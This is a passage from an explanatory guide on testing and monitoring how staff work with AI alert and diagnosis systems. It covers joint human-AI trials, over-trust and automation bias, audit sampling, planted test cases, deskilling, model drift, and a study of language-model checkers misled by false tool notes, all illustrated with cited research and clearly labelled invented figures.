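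The comparison is slightly biased against the pair, because whichever partner scored higher in an experiment may have done so partly by luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer analysis again found a loss, but only 54 of its experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

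Many hospitals and banks can't let the system decide alone, so for them the most important comparison is between analysts who use the system and analysts who work without it. They should still measure the system alone, because if it does much better than analysts using it, the analysts are probably rejecting good advice.

Dividing the work may help. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments also differed in other ways. Practice may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. When people got explanations without feedback, the pair performed 0.31 worse than the better partner alone.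 When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair performed 0.30 better, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and no study varied feedback to test its effect.

A joint test should therefore give participants the same practice and feedback that staff will get on the job. A system could do badly in a test with complete beginners even though staff would soon learn to use it well. Instant feedback could inflate the results for a system whose errors staff normally discover months later, if at all.

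### The Ohio State experiment

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a joint test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. Good performance meant high concern for emergencies and low concern for other patients.

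Everyone saw a chart with the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four displays:

- the chart with no AI help
- the chart with an AI prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- the chart with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- the chart with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, swayed participants even when the annotated data didn't support it.

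Testing the participants and the algorithm separately would have suggested that they would work well together, because unaided participants easily handled some cases that were hard for the algorithm. When participants saw a misleading prediction, they got those cases wrong too. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, so Morey and colleagues don't attribute the errors to lack of effort.

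The percentages describe changes in a score built from the concern ratings, not counts of missed emergencies or harmed patients. The score can fall by more than 100% if it can drop below zero, as it could if it were the concern rating for emergencies minus the rating for other patients. Suppose, for example, that unaided nurses rate emergencies 7 and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. A good prediction that widens the gap to 4.8 points raises the score by 60%. A misleading prediction that leads nurses to rate other patients 0.3 points above emergencies lowers it by 110%.

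The figures also don't show how often each kind of prediction occurs. If nine predictions in ten were of the best kind and one was of the worst, the average effect would still be an improvement of about 43%. A buyer who saw only that average wouldn't know that one prediction in ten was of the worst kind.

Most participants were undergraduates who took part through a course. Only 12 were licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced staff would do, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. Participants had ten cases to learn the tool and couldn't examine the patient or ask a colleague. Although 462 people took part, there were only ten patients, of whom perhaps a few had badly misleading predictions, and the peculiarities of those few could account for much of the loss. The experiment is good evidence that people and a tool can do badly together even when both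 seem promising, but a ward can't use the 96% to 120% range as a forecast.

### Running the test

Organisations seldom test this way. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviews 13 reports on AI agents in nursing, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI working together live. Nuclear power has a more established practice. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, expects the designers of a new control room to show in a simulator that ordinary crews can run the plant safely with it. Much of its guidance carries over to alerts and diagnoses:

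1. Choose cases where the system is strong, middling and wrong. The silent trial supplies real examples. Include false alarms, misses and wrong diagnoses.
2. Recruit the people who will use the system. The NRC rules out members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked because they perform well. The people who run the test should not have worked on the design either, because they can give away the answer they hope for.
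3. Train participants as staff will be trained, but not on the test cases. Try the procedure out first on other people.
4. Compare aided with unaided work. Half the analysts can do one set of cases with the system and a second set without it, while the other half do the reverse. Each case then gets both treatments, and nobody sees it twice.
5. Reproduce the real workload, including the thinnest staffing the organisation allows, interruptions and a queue of waiting cases. The NRC warns that even a good simulation may lack the usual conflict between safety and productivity.
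6. Record whether analysts reach the right decision. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. Their confidence hardly varied between tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Many ran tests and inspected output without ever producing the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, so counting their checks would have been misleading too.

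The results need a separate line for each type of case. Suppose the organisation in the invented example tests its analysts on 60 real incidents, and the system diagnoses 30 correctly and 30 wrongly.

| Invented test | Right cause, analysts alone | Right cause, analysts with system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System's diagnosis right (30 cases) | 80% | 95% |
| System's diagnosis wrong (30 cases) | 70% | 40% |
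| Average over the test | 75% | 67.5% |
| Average at the real error rate (one in ten) | 79% | 89.5% |

The test average makes the system look harmful only because half of the test diagnoses were wrong. At the real error rate, the system helps. Over a week's 80 true alerts, analysts would judge about 11 more correctly where the system is right and two or three fewer where it is wrong. The gain outweighs the loss unless each new error does, on average, more than about 4.5 times as much harm as each error prevented. The organisation needs the first two rows to make that comparison.

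*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy on the 46 questions it had got right, but not meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong, where the AI most needed human help.

### When participants expect errors

Of the invented system's 575 weekly alerts, 8 are real incidents with a wrong diagnosis. A test with the same proportion would need about 2,160 alerts to include 30 such incidents, and reviewing them all would take 720 hours. Any practical test therefore contains a much higher proportion of errors than normal work, and participants who keep finding errors start looking for them.

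Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how much a test can overstate people's performance. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing that it was a study.

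| | Routine work, about 1% cancers | Test session, 50% cancers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal films wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in misses is too large for that. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six readers in the test. The radiologists also knew when they were being tested, so the base rate may not explain the whole gap. Which cause was responsible hardly matters to a buyer, because a joint test usually changes both the base rate and the analysts' awareness of being tested.

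In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), misses fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common. Taking a vote among several people didn't remove this effect.

Both studies varied how common the incidents were, not how often an AI was wrong. Frequent AI errors probably also make people more watchful, since Bahner's students monitored their aid more closely after seeing it miss faults during practice.

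The organisation can run two tests. A short test with many errors shows whether analysts can recognise each kind of error when they are looking for it. A longer test, with a few errors scattered through several shifts of ordinary cases, shows whether they notice errors without being prompted. Analysts who fail the short test probably lack information or skill. If they pass it but fail the long one, workload and habit are more likely causes.

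### How many errors the test needs

Suppose analysts reject all 30 wrong diagnoses in a test. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give surgeons a simple rule for interpreting a record with no complications, now often called the *rule of three*:

Upper 95% limit = 3 / number of cases

If analysts accept none of the wrong diagnoses in a 30-case test, their true acceptance rate could still be about 10%. For analysts who accept a share *p* of wrong diagnoses, the chance of seeing no acceptances in 30 cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%. In the invented example, a 10% rate would mean about 40 accepted errors a year. Lowering this 10% limit to 5% takes 60 cases without an acceptance, and lowering it to 1% takes 300.

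The rule assumes that cases are independent and have the same chance of error. If 30 analysts all reject the same wrong diagnosis, the organisation has learned only about that diagnosis, and testing one analyst on 30 different wrong diagnoses shows only how she performs. A test needs a range of analysts and diagnoses, and even then the effective number of independent cases is usually smaller than the number tested.

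### Setting the pass mark

The organisation should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI medical devices to describe performance criteria set in advance and to report results by subgroup, with confidence intervals. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the agency requires evidence that it helps the people reading the scans perform better, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

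The NRC lists four possible bases for a criterion: an engineering requirement, an existing system, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgement. For most buyers, the natural basis is how their own staff do without the system. A pass in the invented example might require all of the following:

- At real error rates, analysts with the system name the right cause more often than unaided analysts.
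- The upper 95% limit on the share of wrong diagnoses they accept is below 20%.
- They finish the work in the hours available.

With 30 wrong diagnoses, the second condition allows at most two acceptances. A good team whose true acceptance rate for wrong diagnoses is 10% would fail this test about 59% of the time by chance. With 100 wrong diagnoses, the condition allows 13 acceptances, and the same team would pass about 88% of the time. An organisation that can't run the larger test has to choose between a looser limit and a high risk of rejecting a useful system.

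### After a failed test

The NRC wants designers to resolve any failure on a pass-or-fail measure before the design is accepted. What to change depends on where the failures occurred:

- *Redesign* the screen or the workflow if analysts catch errors in the short test but miss them under a normal workload.
- *Narrow the use* if failures cluster in one kind of case. A hospital could keep the alerts for patients recovering from surgery but hide the diagnoses.
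- *Retrain* if analysts had the time and evidence to catch the errors but didn't look. Practice should include the kind of failure they missed.
- *Reject* the system if the pair does no better than unaided staff and none of these changes helps.

After any of the first three, the organisation must retest with new cases, because participants may remember the old ones and the designers have now made changes with those in mind. It should also limit the number of attempts. A team whose true rate of accepting wrong diagnoses is 20% has about a 4% chance of passing the 30-case test by luck, but about a 20% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

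A supplier may offer to correct the errors the test exposed. Morey and colleagues warn against relying on these patches, since no test finds every weakness and a patch can add new ones. Their method is slow and expensive, and they have an interest in promoting it because they developed it, but the warning is sound, since correcting all 30 wrong diagnoses would not make the analysts who accepted them any better at catching the next one.

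## Checking for over-trust in daily operation

Analysts who pass a test before launch may check less carefully a year later, after seeing thousands of correct diagnoses. The system can also become less accurate, and analysts who rely on it as much as before will then be over-trusting it, even if that level of trust was once appropriate. An organisation therefore has to keep measuring how often the system is wrong and what analysts do when it is.

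### Agreement and override rates

The easiest figure to collect is how often analysts accept the system's output. An agreement rate of 98% can mean an excellent system or no checking, but it does set a limit once the organisation knows the system's error rate:

Largest possible share of errors caught = share of diagnoses rejected / share of diagnoses that are wrong

In the invented example, where 10% of diagnoses are wrong, analysts who reject 2% of all diagnoses catch at most 20% of the errors. The share could be zero, since the rejected diagnoses might all have been right. Without an independent measure of the system's errors, the agreement rate doesn't provide this upper limit.

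The override rate, the share of output that analysts reject, has the same weakness. Sánchez points out that a rate near zero may mean uncritical acceptance, but it may also reflect an accurate model, easy cases or a workflow that gives analysts no chance to disagree. A high rate may come from alert fatigue. Setting a target for overrides would make this worse, because an analyst can meet it by rejecting diagnoses at random.

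Agreement also includes cases where the analyst would have given the same answer anyway. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) separated out these cases in *Under what influence*, using four studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Clinicians recorded an answer, saw the AI's, and then answered again.

| | Endoscopy | Spinal X-rays | Heart traces | Knee MRI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
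| Final answer agreed with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Clinician switched to the AI's answer | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Both wrong, as a share of agreements | 11% | 4% | 27% | 9% |
| Good advice: odds of rejecting it relative to accepting it | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Bad advice: odds of following it relative to resisting it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The last two rows cover only advice that could have corrected or spoiled the clinician's first answer. A value above 1 means clinicians made the harmful choice more often than the helpful one.

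The spinal and knee studies had almost identical agreement rates, which alone don't show that the knee readers tended to reject good advice. A manager who saw 71% agreement and urged the knee readers to be more sceptical would have made their main problem worse. The heart-trace study had high agreement, but more than a quarter of the shared answers were wrong.

Averages can also hide which people are most at risk of over-trust. In the heart-trace study, novices who saw the AI's answer without an explanation switched to it in about one case in four, while experts did so in fewer than one in ten.

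Three of the four studies used simulated AI, and the clinicians knew they were taking part in research, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work. The method can still be used wherever the organisation records the analyst's own view before showing the automated diagnosis. A workflow that withholds the diagnosis before hard-to-undo actions already produces that record.

### Better measures

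| Measure | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence opened | Accepted diagnoses where the analyst first opened the readings that could refute them / all accepted diagnoses |
| Wrong output corrected | Wrong diagnoses the analyst rejected / all wrong diagnoses |
| Right output rejected | Right diagnoses the analyst rejected / all right diagnoses |
| Time per case | Median review time, separately for routine cases and for cases where the evidence conflicts |

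The first and last measures can be taken from the system's own log with little effort. Clicks can mislead, though, because some of Manzey's students opened every reading but failed to take in what it showed. Clicks are also useless if a well-designed screen puts all the evidence beside the diagnosis, because the analyst has nothing to open. In that case, a better record is a one-line note of the finding that led the analyst to accept or reject the diagnosis.

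Review time is most useful when compared across kinds of case, because the students in Manzey's study slowed down when they caught a wrong diagnosis. A team that spends three minutes on every alert, whether or not the readings conflict, is probably not weighing the evidence. An experienced analyst who is quick on routine cases and slow on odd ones may be working very well.

The two middle measures require an independent review. In the invented example, a reviewer who checks a random 20 of the week's 80 true alerts will find about two wrong diagnoses a week, or 26 in three months. The review takes about seven hours a week. If analysts had corrected 13 of the 26, the estimated correction rate would be 50%, give or take 19 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a team that catches most errors from one that catches almost none.

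### Auditing silence

None of these measures covers incidents for which the system raised no alert. In the invented example, a random audit of 500 of the 9,425 unflagged cases would find one of the 20 misses on average, with roughly a 35% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, an audit that found none would still be compatible with up to about 57 misses a week, nearly three times the actual number. At 20 minutes a case, the audit would also take 167 hours, almost as long as reviewing all the alerts.

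Reviewers can find many more misses with the same effort if they sample by risk, as in local validation. Suppose 12 of the 20 misses are among the 425 unflagged cases with the highest scores, and the other eight are among the remaining 9,000.

| Invented audit of 500 cases | Cases reviewed | Misses found, on average | Each miss found counts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 425 highest-scoring unflagged cases | 250 | 7 | 1.7 |
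| Other 9,000 unflagged cases | 250 | 0.2 | 36 |

This audit finds about seven misses instead of one. The weights in the last column convert these into an estimate of the misses among all unflagged cases. Because the second row has a large weight, the estimate rises sharply whenever the audit finds a low-scoring miss. That row is worth keeping even though checking it almost never finds a miss, because low-scoring misses are incidents that the system doesn't recognise at all, such as a new kind of fraud, and an audit confined to near misses would never find them.

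Following up outcomes avoids rereading normal cases. Breast-screening programmes count interval cancers, which come to light between one screening round and the next. Sánchez describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two people, then compared interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the AI-supported arm was no worse. The count includes cancers missed by the readers as well as the AI, and both kinds of miss matter to the women screened. The drawback of following up outcomes is that they can take a long time to emerge. A hospital can usually learn within days whether an unflagged patient went to intensive care, but a bank may wait years for a conviction.

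Auditors should look hardest for misses that people would have caught by themselves. Sánchez cites a 2026 eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had filled the test set with AI errors, so the fall may be smaller in practice, but an older mammography experiment by Alberdi's team also found a fall. If auditors find an unflagged case with plain signs of an incident, they should ask whether anyone looked at it and what that person concluded.

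### Planted test cases

An organisation can also insert test cases with known answers into normal work. Airports have done this the longest, using *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the alarm button, the machine immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback.

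In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, so the scores do reflect some real detection ability. But they overstate it, because screeners detected planted images more often than real items. In earlier research, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

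Scoring individuals fairly takes many planted cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 where a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. The number of images needed rose as scores approached the maximum, because easy images no longer separated good screeners from very good ones.

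Planted cases may also make people more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T and were followed by feedback. In later experiments the students looked for either a T or an O, and they improved mainly at finding the letter that the researchers had planted more often. A hospital that planted only cases of bleeding misdiagnosed as sepsis might therefore make its staff better at catching that error but not others. Finding letters on a screen is very different from checking patients' diagnoses, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether the benefit extends to complex searches.

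In the invented example, planting cases equal to 3% of the 575 alerts would add about 17 cases and six hours of review a week. Each of the five analysts would see three or four a week, so it would take about seven months for each to see 100 and more than a year to see 214. Planted cases are therefore better for checking the team as a whole than for ranking analysts. A planted incident without an alert is also useful only if reviewers examine unflagged cases. Mammogram readers do, because they examine every film, but investigators at some banks never open unflagged accounts.

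The ethical limits on these tests are much tighter in live care than at an airport, where a planted gun causes a few seconds' delay. A false diagnosis could lead to a real patient being treated for it, and a fake emergency could pull a nurse away from a genuine one. A hospital should use past or invented patients, keep them out of real records, and reveal the test before anybody orders a drug or leaves the desk. Evans's team stayed close to these limits when it slipped old mammograms into radiologists' routine work.

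Staff should know that the hospital plants test cases, but not which cases are planted. A nurse who knows this may still dismiss a real alert as a test. Buser and colleagues mention a related risk at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contains no planted image.

### Loss of skill

People who use a system every day may get worse at the work it does for them. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark polyps during colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. According to Sánchez, the share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop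 of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so tired or hurried doctors could account for the drop in detection. He also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, as opposed to changing their habits. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers' defence that detection fell in several centres and among most of the endoscopists. That makes one careless doctor an unlikely cause, but a heavier workload could have affected everyone.

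In a letter on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to others, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. In their published reply, Budzyń's team described their study as hypothesis-generating.

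A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
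| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. But the Polish endoscopists were still using the AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a temporary habit of waiting for the AI's marks could explain both results. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. And the trial excluded polyps under 5 mm, which AI often helps to find. A modest loss among experienced doctors remains possible.

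Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. This is sensible, but neither study tested whether such practice preserves skill, or how much is enough. Reliably detecting a fall in skill as large as the Polish one (with 80% power) would take about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period, so a department could see it overall but not in an individual doctor's record. If the AI does find more growths, more will also be missed in patients examined without it, a risk that practice on recorded cases avoids.

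### Changes in the system or its data

*Drift* is a gradual or sudden change that makes old error rates out of date. For example, the supplier may update the model, a laboratory may switch to a new test, or criminals may change their methods. Sánchez notes that clinicians, who see alerts one patient at a time, can't judge whether a model still performs well across a population.

Counting alerts reveals only some of these changes. The invented system raises 575 alerts a week, give or take about 48 by chance. If its sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the misses would double from 20 to 40, but alerts would fall only to 555, a drop too small to distinguish from chance variation. The outcome follow-up and the audit of high-scoring unflagged cases are much more likely to reveal the change.

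After every model update or threshold change, the organisation should rerun a fixed set of past cases and compare the new answers with the old ones case by case. This detects changes in the model but not in the incoming data. The kidney-scan model that failed its silent trial because of a new image format would still have passed tests on the old images. Staff therefore also need to monitor the inputs, including missing values, units and file types. They should tell analysts what has changed, because experience with the old version may no longer be a good guide.

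### Speed targets

A manager can create over-trust without changing the system, simply by setting a target for closed alerts. Suppose analysts in the invented example must close 24 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 20 minutes. Accepting a diagnosis takes 20 minutes, while rejecting one takes 40, because the analyst has to find the real cause and write up her reasons. Each rejection puts her one alert behind. She can meet the target by accepting every diagnosis, and her record will look excellent because the system is right nine times in ten.

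Dropping the target for closed alerts may let a queue build up. It is better to credit analysts with the time it normally takes to reject a diagnosis, and to measure how long urgent alerts wait rather than how many alerts each analyst closes. Managers can test whether a target is harmful by relaxing it for a few weeks on some shifts. If analysts then correct more wrong diagnoses without rejecting more right ones, the target was too tight.

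### A second model as checker

Checking by people is slow, so some organisations will want a language model to review the first system's output. But the language model can also defer to the system it is checking. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models short pieces of code, along with notes from a conventional analysis program, and asked whether each piece contained a security flaw. Some notes were true, while others falsely described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions and 11 model configurations from four vendors.

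Models detected real flaws up to 19 percentage points less often when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy. Models disputed them far more often than false assurances because they looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. A further test on seven new models confirmed the imbalance. The pattern resembles people's tendency to miss problems when no alarm sounds, in that an all-clear ends the search that a warning would prompt.

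Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The best instruction raised accuracy in the first set of cases but failed on new ones. Checking each note in a separate request and then showing the model which notes were false recovered 12 points for one model. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

Liu and Gao tested code, where the model can usually see all the text it needs to check a note. Medical or banking records may be harder. Still, their results suggest giving a checker the original data and individual claims to test, such as "haemoglobin is stable", before it sees the first system's conclusion. The organisation should measure the checker's errors as it measures an analyst's. Planting errors is much easier with the checker than with an analyst, because the checker can work on copies of records with no patient or customer at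 risk. Analysts also need to know how often the two models are wrong together, or they will treat agreement as independent confirmation.

### Warning signs and suspension

| Warning sign | Likely causes | First response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rises while the system's error rate stays the same | Habit, heavier workload | Have someone review accepted diagnoses without seeing the system's answer |
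| Reviews take the same short time whatever the case | Speed target, evidence too hard to reach | Relax the target and watch some reviews |
| Analysts reject many correct diagnoses | Alert fatigue, distrust after a visible failure | Show them current error rates and cut needless alerts |
| Outsiders or later harm reveal incidents without alerts | Lower sensitivity, a new kind of incident | Audit unflagged cases and add manual checks |
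| Alerts stop, or inputs go missing | Broken data feed, faulty update | Suspend the system and tell staff that silence means nothing |
| Performance without the system falls | Lost practice, workload, harder cases | Repeat the measurement and schedule unaided practice |

The organisation can suspend only part of the system. If wrong diagnoses are getting past analysts, it can hide the diagnoses and keep the alerts. If the system acts on its own, the organisation should first remove its ability to do so, while staff find out which cases the fault affected.

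Switching off the alerts as well can do more harm than the fault. At the prices in the invented example, the working system costs about $261,500 a week in reviews, needless actions and misses. Even if searching by staff cost nothing, switching the system off would be cheaper only if they could find at least 74 of the 100 weekly incidents unaided. If the system's sensitivity had fallen to 40%, they would need to find only 34. Before an emergency, the organisation should use its audits of unaided work to estimate how many incidents staff can find without the system. It should also give someone on every shift the authority to suspend the system and call in extra staff.
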